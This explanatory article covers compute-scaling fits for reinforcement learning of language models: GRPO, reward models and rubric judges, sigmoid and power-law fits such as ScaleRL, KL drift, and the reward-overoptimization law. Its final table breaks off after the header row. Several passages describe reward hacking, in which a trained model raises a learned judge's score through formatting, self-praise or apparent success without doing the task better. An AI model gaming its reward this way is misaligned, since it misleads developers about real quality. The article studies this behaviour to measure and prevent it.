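# Compute-scaling fits for reinforcement learning when the reward is a learned model

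## What is being trained, and what is being measured?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, each response gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually also a stage where the model learns to imitate example answers. RL now uses a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours and notes that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

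At such prices, nobody can run every candidate recipe to the end. A recipe is the full set of training choices in an RL run, such as loss, batch size, normalisation and length control. Compute-scaling fits are a proposed solution. Developers run each recipe for a while, fit a smooth curve to its score against the compute used, and use the curve to predict where a longer run would end up. Khatri and colleagues built their version on maths problems, where a program can check the answers. Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way, so the score comes from another model.

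### One training step

A training step is a single update to the model's parameters. For example, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each step in training DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses in all. A program scores every response, and the training software compares the responses to the same question before making the update. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million scored responses.

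The comparison within the group follows a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO takes the average of the group instead. If response i has score r_i, its advantage is

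A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right responses and lowers it in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how far one update can change these probabilities. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) discusses this case.

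Dividing by the standard deviation matters when scores are fractional. If half of a group scores 0.80 and the other half 0.82, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half 1. A judge's slight bias toward tidy headings can then push the model as hard as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Some recipes divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or skip the division. Khatri and colleagues found that the three variants performed similarly, but they trained on maths, so the result may not hold for a learned reward.

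### Counting the compute

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a run's FLOP count is the total it performs. Steps are the third common unit, and there is no fixed conversion between the three. The longest run of Khatri and colleagues, on a model with 8 billion parameters, used 100,000 GPU-hours over 7,400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model trained on different chips, used the same number of GPU-hours over 10,400 steps. Longer responses and bigger batches make each step use more compute.

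GPU-hours also include idle time, which FLOPs leave out. Khatri and colleagues tested a set-up that keeps processors from waiting for the slowest response, and it reached about the same final performance in far fewer GPU-hours. A FLOP count would miss most of that gain. The choice of unit complicates everything that follows, because the fits on maths problems use GPU-hours, while experiments with learned rewards mostly report steps or a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

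Khatri and colleagues plot a pass rate on the vertical axis. They held 1,000 prompts out of training from a maths dataset of about 53,000, and every 100 steps they had the model answer each one 16 times. The score is the average share of correct answers. Holding out prompts prevents the model from raising its score by memorising the training questions, but it does not protect against a fault in the scoring itself.

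### When a program gives the score

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* prints the following problem among its examples of training data. Take positive real numbers a_1, …, a_n that add up to 17, and let S_n be the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a_1²) + √(3² + a_2²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + a_n²).

The task is to find the one n for which S_n is a whole number. The minimum, S_n, is √(n⁴ + 289), which equals 145 when n = 12, so the answer is 12. The model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where the checking program finds it and compares it with 12. For a coding problem, the software runs the response against a set of test cases.

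The program checks only the final answer, so it gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to a good derivation with a slip in the last line. Even here, the score is a proxy for the ability to solve the problem. It is a close proxy, though, because over a thousand varied problems there are few ways to keep producing the right number without solving them.

### When a model gives the score

Another prompt from the same source is "write a short poem ending in 'was tentacles all along'". A program can check whether the response ends with those four words, but not whether the poem is good.

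One answer is a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one the labeller preferred. The usual link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the other response, and r the reward model's score. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scale has no natural zero and no maximum, whereas a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

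In the classic procedure, human labellers rank several responses to a prompt, and each ranking is then split into pairs. DeepSeek-AI used a model for the labelling too. It collected 66,000 pairs and had its DeepSeek-V3 model judge each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. It discarded pairs without a clear difference and kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers.

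The other common answer is a judge: a general language model that marks each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use the weighted share of criteria that the response meets,

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. As an invented example, take the prompt "My child has a fever of 39 °C. What should I do?" and three criteria: the reply asks the child's age (weight 5), it lists the signs that call for a doctor at once (weight 3), and it is well organised (weight 2). A reply that meets the last two scores 0.5. Yang and colleagues point out that generic criteria like the third recur across many prompts. A model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary collects that credit everywhere, whatever the answer contains.

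Reward models and judges both supply a learned reward. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that in large runs they are prone to reward hacking, in which the trained model raises its score without doing the task better. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last RL stage.

### Proxy score, gold score and true quality

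The proxy score is the score that training optimises. True quality is what the designers want from the responses, and nobody observes it directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation between them as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in the learned reward averages out over many responses, but bias does not. Because the update depends only on the total reward, training can raise the total by raising the bias term. Whether this happens depends on whether bias or response quality is easier for the model being trained to change.

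To find out which term is growing, researchers need a gold score, which is a more trusted score that plays no part in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, used its judgements to train smaller reward models, and optimised against those. Yang and colleagues train with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, and grade the same model's responses every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much and would be too expensive to score every training response. Wang, Hao and colleagues add a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response shows a planted habit, such as praising itself, and use the score without the bonus as the gold score.

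All of these are still stand-ins. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out one source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people intend. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. The judge used by Wang, Hao and colleagues lacks the planted bias but keeps any biases it already had. Yang and colleagues state that their stronger judge is not ground truth, so they draw conclusions from the direction in which the two scores move, not from the size of the gap between them. A constant bias would shift the gold curve up or down, but it could not make the curve fall while the proxy score rises.

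That argument is sound, but it does not cover two cases. The first is a gold judge whose errors change as the model's style changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it by looking at the particular criteria on which the judges disagree. The second is a bias that both judges share, which makes agreement between proxy and gold weaker evidence than it seems. If both reward confident, well-formatted prose, both scores can rise while quality stays the same, and the logs will show no sign of a problem.

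### How far the model has moved

The standard measure of how much RL has changed a model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's distribution over responses, π, and the starting model's, π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all responses y.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one bulleted and one plain, and the starting model writes each half the time. After training, it writes the bulleted one 90% of the time. Then KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL can be much larger for real responses because many more are possible. For example, drawing 1,000 responses and always keeping the best one gives a KL of about 6 nats, by a formula that Gao and colleagues use.

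For small shifts, KL grows with the square of the shift. In the example, moving from 50% to 55% gives a KL of 0.005 nats, and moving twice as far, to 60%, gives four times as much, 0.020. Gao and colleagues therefore plot their scores against the drift distance, d = √KL, which is 0.61 for the 90% case. They also found that without any penalty KL grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. This allows a rough conversion between plots against drift and plots against compute, as long as the recipe stays fixed. The conversion is unreliable across different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues warn that some methods increase KL much faster than others, and that a model can drift in directions that affect neither score.

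Designers can also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model. With a KL penalty, the objective becomes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the model near its starting point for long. The basic algorithm of Khatri and colleagues has no KL term.

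When answers can be checked, leaving out the KL penalty is easy to defend, because drift from the initial model does no harm if the answers are right. When the reward is a learned model, the penalty is a common safeguard, but "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al.) found that it helped little. The gold score depended on how far the model had drifted, not on the penalty coefficient β, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. The paper notes that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

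### The score on the vertical axis

Khatri and colleagues fit a curve that is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute, with one parameter for its ceiling and another for its steepness. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), such fits are mainly used to compare design choices on a given base model and decide which algorithm to run for much longer. For that purpose, the score has to measure what we want from the model, or something very close to it. The score on held-out maths problems is so close that this assumption is easy to overlook.

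When a reward model or a judge replaces the checker, the vertical axis shows a proxy score. Where the gold score has also been logged, it can rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps climbing, and a curve fitted to the proxy score alone may look just as smooth. It is then unclear how far the fitted ceiling, the steepness and the ranking of recipes still apply to the quality we want.

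## How does the sigmoidal fit work, and how well has it predicted?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how to forecast an RL run from its early stages. They posted the results in October 2025 and presented them in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their method reduces each run to three numbers and ranks recipes by them. They assembled the top-ranked recipe, which they call ScaleRL, from existing techniques.

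### The curve

The sigmoidal fit has the form

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_C is the pass rate on held-out prompts after C GPU-hours of training, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. The asymptote A is the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R_0 is the total possible gain. When C equals the midpoint C_mid, the denominator is 2 and the model has made half of that gain. The efficiency exponent B controls how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint and how quickly it approaches A.

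B is easier to grasp after a rearrangement. Let q be the share of the total gain made so far. Then

q / (1 − q) = (C/C_mid)^B.

The left side is the ratio of gain made to gain remaining. With B = 1.92, each doubling of compute multiplies this ratio by 2^1.92, or about 3.8. The ratio is 1 at the midpoint, 3.8 at twice the midpoint compute and 14 at four times. With B = 1, the ratio would double each time.

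For ScaleRL on a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues give A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. An example also needs a starting pass rate, so suppose that R_0 is 0.30. At 8,000 GPU-hours, (2,542/8,000)^1.92 is 0.111, and

R = 0.30 + 0.31/1.111 = 0.579.

At 16,000 GPU-hours the same term is 0.029, and

R = 0.30 + 0.31/1.029 = 0.601.

The second 8,000 GPU-hours add about 2 percentage points. By the fitted curve, the model has made 90% of its total gain at 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% at 16,000, whatever the value of R_0.

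### From a training run to three numbers

The fit uses held-out pass rates, one for every 100 steps. Each rate averages 16,000 responses, so its standard error from sampling is at most 0.004.

Khatri and colleagues leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training prompts, out of the fit. During that period the pass rate rises steeply and almost linearly, and less stable recipes often stop improving or fluctuate. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, chosen because later cutoffs left too few points and earlier ones added noise.

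Fitting all three parameters at once proved difficult, so the procedure searches a grid of 7,100 pairs of A and C_mid. A runs from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and C_mid takes 100 evenly spaced values between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each pair, a standard least-squares routine finds the best B, and the procedure keeps the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. The fitted asymptote, A, therefore cannot exceed 0.800. This limit does no harm for a pass rate that levels off near 0.6, but a score on another scale would need a different grid.

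At roughly 1.5 GPU-hours per step, the range from 1,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours contains only about 43 measurements. Khatri and colleagues ran their first round of comparisons for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which leaves about 15 measurements to determine three parameters. They acknowledge that highly robust fits would take hundreds or thousands of measurements per run, which they did not have enough compute to do for every recipe.

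*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports three training runs of ScaleRL, done to measure how much the fitted asymptote A varies by chance. A varied by at most 0.015 either way, and the paper adopts a margin of error of 0.02, so two recipes whose asymptotes are within 0.02 of each other count as tied. Three runs of one stable recipe are weak evidence for a margin applied to all recipes, including much less stable ones. The paper gives no general margin for the scaling exponent B, because the uncertainty in B depends on the algorithm and on A.

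For long, stable runs, the fitting window makes little difference. On the largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. Starting at 5,000 gave 0.645 and 1.67, and using the whole run gave 0.655 and 1.56.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) includes a similar check on a different task, theorem proving. Its researchers fitted the same curve to the share of training problems solved so far, measuring compute by the number of generated responses. They refitted it without the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, and again after randomly deleting half the points. The fitted asymptote varied by 1.1%. They use the fit only as an additional metric, not as a substitute for long runs, because nobody can observe the true asymptote. Their score is also unusually easy to fit, because the share of problems solved so far can never go down.

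### Why not a power law?

Researchers who study pretraining usually fit a power law, which in this setting would be

R_C = A − D/C^B,

with D a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried it on the 100,000 GPU-hour run. Fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave an asymptote of 1.0, a perfect score, while the run itself levelled off near 0.65. Moving the start of the window to 5,000 GPU-hours brought the asymptote down to 0.74. The power law found the right value only from late windows, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. By then most of the money is gone, and the purpose of the fit was to save it.

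The power-law fit fails because a power law closely matches the sigmoid only late in a run. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R_0) × C_mid^B. Plotted against log compute, a power law is steepest at the left edge and then flattens, whereas a sigmoid gets steeper until its midpoint. This run's midpoint was near 10,900 GPU-hours, so a fit that starts at 1,500 includes a long stretch where the curve steepens. A power law can approximate that stretch only with a very small exponent, which makes it almost a straight line and puts the ceiling far too high.

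### The forecasts

Khatri and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to the first part of a run, then continuing the run and comparing the new measurements with the curve. For three repeat runs of ScaleRL and a set of variants, they fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and trained to 16,000. For the largest run, they fitted up to 50,000 and trained to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token, they fitted up to 16,000 and forecast performance at 45,000. The later measurements fell close to the extrapolated curve in all these cases, and also in runs with larger batches, responses of up to about 32,000 tokens, or a mixture of maths and code. Interconnects describes the fits as using a quarter of the compute to predict the rest, but these tests used between a third and a half of it.

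The table gives some of the published values. The standard run uses batches of 768 responses, 16 per prompt, and limits each response to about 14,000 tokens.

| Run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8 responses per prompt | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Responses up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
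| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

These numbers also suggest that the forecast for the 100,000 GPU-hour run was fairly easy. That run used the larger batch, and by its fitted curve it had made 93% of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at the end. If it started at 0.30, the second half added 1.6 percentage points, so a guess of no further change would have been off by only that much. The test does show that performance neither collapsed nor began a second climb over the last 50,000 GPU-hours, which is useful to know before paying for them. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict a high final score while performance is still far below it.

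That ability would matter when choosing a batch size. The larger batch has the higher asymptote, but its midpoint comes more than four times as late. On the fitted curves, it overtakes the standard batch somewhere between 25,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours if both start at a pass rate between 0.30 and 0.45. Anyone who compared the two runs at 8,000 GPU-hours would pick the smaller batch. A fit should correct this mistake, but at that stage the large-batch run has not reached its midpoint, and its ceiling is still mostly guesswork. Extrapolation is least reliable for slow-starting recipes, where it would be most useful.

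### How the fits rank recipes

Khatri and colleagues rank recipes by asymptote first because, as they explain in the slides for their talk, more training can't make up for a low asymptote. If two asymptotes are within 0.02 of each other, they compare the recipes' efficiency. They refit every curve with A fixed at the runs' average asymptote and prefer the recipe with the higher B.

The refit is necessary because a curve with a slightly lower ceiling (A) and a steeper rise (B) passes through nearly the same points. In the table, for example, A drops from 0.610 to 0.585 and B rises from 1.92 to 2.44 with 8 responses per prompt, yet Khatri and colleagues describe the curves for 8 to 32 responses per prompt as essentially unchanged. Comparing the raw B values would have suggested a big difference in efficiency.

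The rule is incomplete, though, because B measures how steep the curve is but not how much compute it takes to reach the midpoint. In the table, training with long responses has almost the same B as the standard run, but reaches its midpoint at more than four times the compute. Those two runs can still be ranked by their difference in A. When two recipes have the same A, the one with the higher B is guaranteed to lead only at very large compute budgets, and a recipe with an earlier midpoint may perform better at any budget available to the developer.

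ScaleRL came out of a first round of experiments that each changed one thing in a baseline similar to GRPO. Two changes raised the asymptote, A, a lot. The first was to do the last layer's arithmetic in 32-bit precision in both the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. The two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the higher precision reduced this mismatch, raising A from 0.52 to 0.61. The second was to replace the loss of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with CISPO. DAPO's loss ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update, while CISPO keeps every token and caps how heavily each one counts.

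ScaleRL also runs generation and training at the same time, so that processors rarely wait. When a response runs too long, the software inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up and it should answer. ScaleRL drops prompts whose responses all got the same score, and permanently removes a prompt once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. It normalises advantages over the whole batch and averages the loss prompt by prompt.

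In the leave-one-out test, Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, put one component at a time back to its earlier setting, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all the variants reached the same asymptote, to within the margin of 0.02. They differed mainly in efficiency. After the refit, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with the DAPO loss. If both had the same midpoint, the DAPO version would need about 22% more compute than ScaleRL to reach 95% of its gain.

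The precision fix raised the asymptote by nine points in the baseline but by almost nothing in the finished recipe, at least on the 8-billion-parameter model. On Scout, removing it did hurt performance. The asymptote therefore depends on the whole recipe and the model, and a component that raises it in one setting may not raise it in another. The distinction between components that raise the asymptote and those that speed up the climb towards it isn't firm either. Khatri and colleagues find in their main text that overlapping generation with training leaves A about the same and improves B, but in an appendix they list it among the few choices that shift A. They keep the seemingly redundant parts of ScaleRL because those parts make training more stable.

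### Runs that the curve cannot describe

Many of the recipes compared in the paper broke down if they ran for long enough. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the paper's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe after about 6,000. The usual warning sign was truncated responses, which hit the length limit before reaching an answer. When 10% to 15% of responses were truncated, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Runs with GSPO, another loss function, sometimes diverged midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the smaller model but not for Scout.

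A sigmoid cannot describe a run that improves and then breaks down, because the curve rises everywhere when A is above R_0 and B is positive. A fit to the data from before the breakdown returns an ordinary asymptote that the run never reaches. Khatri and colleagues sensibly compare unstable recipes over the stretch before the breakdown, recommend watching the truncation rate, and say that predictable scaling is a property of stable recipes. But they learned which recipes were stable by running them, not from the fit. A developer with 4,000 GPU-hours of data on a new recipe does not know whether the run will stay stable.

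They also found that with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out prompts kept rising. The fitted score stopped tracking a wider measure of ability even though the reward was for correct answers to maths problems, which is about as reliable as rewards get. In general they found that the two measures moved together, and they leave a full study of generalisation to others.

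### Does the forecast carry over to other tasks?

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems. A second run added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Khatri and colleagues had fitted performance on held-out prompts from the training data, but these curves were fitted to performance on five public benchmarks: three of maths, one of coding (LiveCodeBench) and one of planning (ACPBench).

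The sigmoid was compared with a simpler log-linear formula, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps and diverged only when the runs were extended. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run that included code flattened, and the sigmoid followed it better on most of the benchmarks and on their average. Forecasts were good for the maths benchmarks but brittle for coding and planning. The average was smoother than the individual curves, so a good fit to it doesn't guarantee a good forecast for any one benchmark.

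For the maths-only run on LiveCodeBench, the model scored about 35% at step 200, and the fit gave an asymptote of A = 1.0, the highest value allowed, with a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours. The data were close to a straight line, which contains no information about a ceiling, so the fit should not be read as a forecast of perfect coding. For the run that included code, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same LiveCodeBench scores twice, and got A = 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in steps. The results differed because GPU-hours per step rose as responses grew longer. The difference of 0.105 is five times the margin of error that Khatri and colleagues use to separate recipes.

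This test is harsher than the original because its benchmarks are smaller and noisier than 1,000 held-out prompts, and 200 steps is a short run. It therefore doesn't contradict the ScaleRL results, but it shows how much those results depend on long runs and a well-matched score.

### Why a sigmoid fits at all

Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it worked. Cheng and colleagues looked for a reason, using a simplified mathematical model of RL. In their model, a language model first selects a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL changes how often it selects each strategy. Take a single training problem, and let p be the probability of selecting a valid strategy. Once the model executes valid strategies as well as it ever will, and if the KL penalty is very small, p obeys

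dp/dC = k [p(1 − p)]²,

where k is a constant and C counts training time. Growth is slow when p is near 0, because the model rarely selects a valid strategy and has little success to learn from. It is slow again near 1, because little is left to correct. The result is an S-shape.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a sigmoid in log compute approximates this process over a limited window, though the match is not exact. If p rises from a to b within the window, the largest error is at most a constant times (b − a)², so halving b − a cuts the bound to a quarter. They prove the same kind of bound for the log-linear formula, and neither formula is always better. In one of their examples, where p rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 4.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the log-linear formula. They also state that the fitted A need not equal the reward at which training would finally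 settle.

We can solve the equation to check how far apart the two can be. If p starts at 0.1 and k is 1, p reaches 0.3 at C = 9.7, 0.5 at 13.3, 0.8 at 19.8 and 0.95 at 38.1, and its true limit is 1. With R_0 fixed at 0.1, a sigmoid through the points at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 has an asymptote of 1.11, which is impossible for a probability. A sigmoid through the points at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 has an asymptote of 0.96. The example has no noise and the process never changes, so the 0.15 difference between the asymptotes comes only from which points were fitted.

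Real runs train on thousands of problems at once, and averaging over them may produce a curve closer to a sigmoid. Fits to several windows of Khatri and colleagues' largest run gave about the same asymptote, A. Still, the proof gives more support for using the fit to interpolate and make short forecasts than for treating A as a physical limit.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the slope of the fitted curve against log compute is (A − R_0) × B × q(1 − q). A recipe with a large B can therefore still improve slowly if it has little left to gain or is far from its midpoint.

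### Formulas without a ceiling

If the ceiling is so hard to pin down before a run saturates, one option is to leave it out. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this for chess. They pretrained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human games, and then used RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Few of their runs lasted long enough to level off, so they replaced the sigmoid with its straight-line approximation,

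R(C) = R_ref + b (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, R_ref is the fitted score at that amount, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

Shen and colleagues found that R_ref and the slope b both depended on pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss, which predicted human moves better, had a higher R_ref. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest reference compute and 0.99 at the highest. The slope b rose with the amount of pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.84. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on maths text showed the same pattern. This matters for ranking recipes because Khatri and colleagues fit their curve for a fixed model and fixed training data, and a curve fitted on one base model may not transfer to another.

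A straight line eventually passes 100%, and it also misleads before then. On the easiest puzzles, strong models had low fitted slopes because their scores were already close to the maximum, so a ranking by slope would have penalized them for scoring well. Shen and colleagues therefore present the formula as a local trend for benchmarks that the models have not yet saturated.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, went back to a power law. They trained 63 models on more than 50,000 maths problems, using the Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their score is the failure rate L, one minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems, and they fitted

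log L = −k log C + E.

If k were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the failure rate by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, taking it from 50% to about 40%. The exponent k depends on the number of parameters N through k = K_max/(1 + N_0/N), so larger models learn more efficiently, but the advantage levels off as N grows. Fits to models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model, and fits to the early part of a run closely predicted the rest. The fits explained more than 99% of the variance, and did so again on Llama 3 models.

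The power law that Tan and colleagues use differs from the one that Khatri and colleagues rejected. Khatri and colleagues made the ceiling a free parameter, and the fit estimated it incorrectly. Tan and colleagues have no such parameter. Their formula assumes that the failure rate approaches zero with enough compute, which amounts to an asymptote of 1.0 for every model and recipe. The largest models they tested peaked at pass rates of about 59% (Qwen) and 50% (Llama), far below the level where that assumption would matter, and they describe the near-constant efficiency as a feature of the rapid climb. Their formula can forecast a climb and compare how fast models improve, but it can't predict that one recipe will stall at 0.52 and another at 0.61.

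Their experiments also found limits that a rising curve would not show. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repetitions the models began to overfit and did worse on held-out problems. As their maths improved, the models gained only marginally on code and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

### The choice of score

All of these fits take the score as given. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how much depends on the score, using small neural networks that play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Here too a program computes the reward, but as a running total of points for different achievements rather than a pass or fail.

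The natural score is the average number of points per game, but it extrapolated badly. In Craftax, a line against log compute did not fit even the data used to draw it. Zheng and colleagues then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They had all the trained agents play the same set of levels and compared them in pairs, counting a win for whichever agent got more points on a level. They computed ratings from the win rates with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also links a reward model's scores to preferences. Elo rose along a nearly straight line, by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. Lines fitted to results up to 10^17 FLOPs gave win-rate forecasts that were off by about 6 percentage points at 10^18 FLOPs and about 11 at 10^19, where the forecasts were too high in both games.

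In Craftax, the ranking of two networks also reversed as compute increased. The larger network did better at 10^14 FLOPs, worse at three times that budget, and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in what the agents were learning. Fighting enemies is easy and earns points early on. Entering the dungeon is harder but earns more, and agents that learned to do it stopped fighting, since the first dungeon door opens without a fight. Replacing one skill with another took no extra capacity, so the smaller network did better because it had played more practice games. A smooth trend fitted across all the budgets would have hidden this reversal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws need not exist for arbitrary RL environments, because the shape of the curve depends on how the rewards and the learning process interact.

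Their switch to Elo made the score predictable partly by discarding information about what the agents had achieved. Elo measures how an agent compares with the others in the pool, and it has no direct connection to the task. An agent that gains 200 points wins more often, but it hasn't necessarily learned to do anything in particular. They warn that forecasts in Elo may be less informative where the size of a reward is meaningful.

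## How does true quality move when the reward is learned?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the rise and fall of the gold score, and later work still starts from it. They used GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than today's models, so the shape of the curves matters more now than the exact values.

### An experiment with a known answer

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter gold model to label the data because human judgements would have cost too much for so many runs. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

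They optimised in two ways. The first was PPO. The second was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the model writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 10.0 nats for 60,000 responses.

After normalization, the starting model averages 0 on every reward model's scale, and the gold scores have a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting model's average.

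The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts, because scores on single prompts jump around. One prompt in their paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 responses to choose from, a proxy with 12 million parameters picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 responses, it picks a rambling description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picks an answer about potholes, and the gold score rises back to 0.55.

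### The law and its peak

For PPO, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score at drift distance d follows

gold = d(α − β ln d).

For best-of-n, it follows

gold = d(α − βd).

Each method has its own α and β, found by fitting the formula to the measurements. This β is different from the KL penalty coefficient, which is also usually written β.

In the PPO formula, α is the gold score at d = 1, because ln 1 = 0. It describes how much quality improves early in training, and β describes how fast further drift reduces that gain.

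To find the peak, set the slope of the PPO curve to zero. The slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At the peak distance d*, α − β ln d* equals β, so the peak gold score is βd*. The gold score falls back to zero, the starting model's level, when ln d = α/β, which is at e × d*, or about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the model it started from.

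For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 (invented values). The gain peaks at 1.79 standard deviations when d* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or a KL divergence of 20 nats. It falls back to zero at d = 12.2, or 148 nats.

If we measure drift relative to its value at the peak, u = d/d*, the gold score as a share of its maximum is u(1 − ln u), whatever the values of α and β. All PPO curves that obey the law therefore have the same shape.

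| Drift distance relative to the peak | KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
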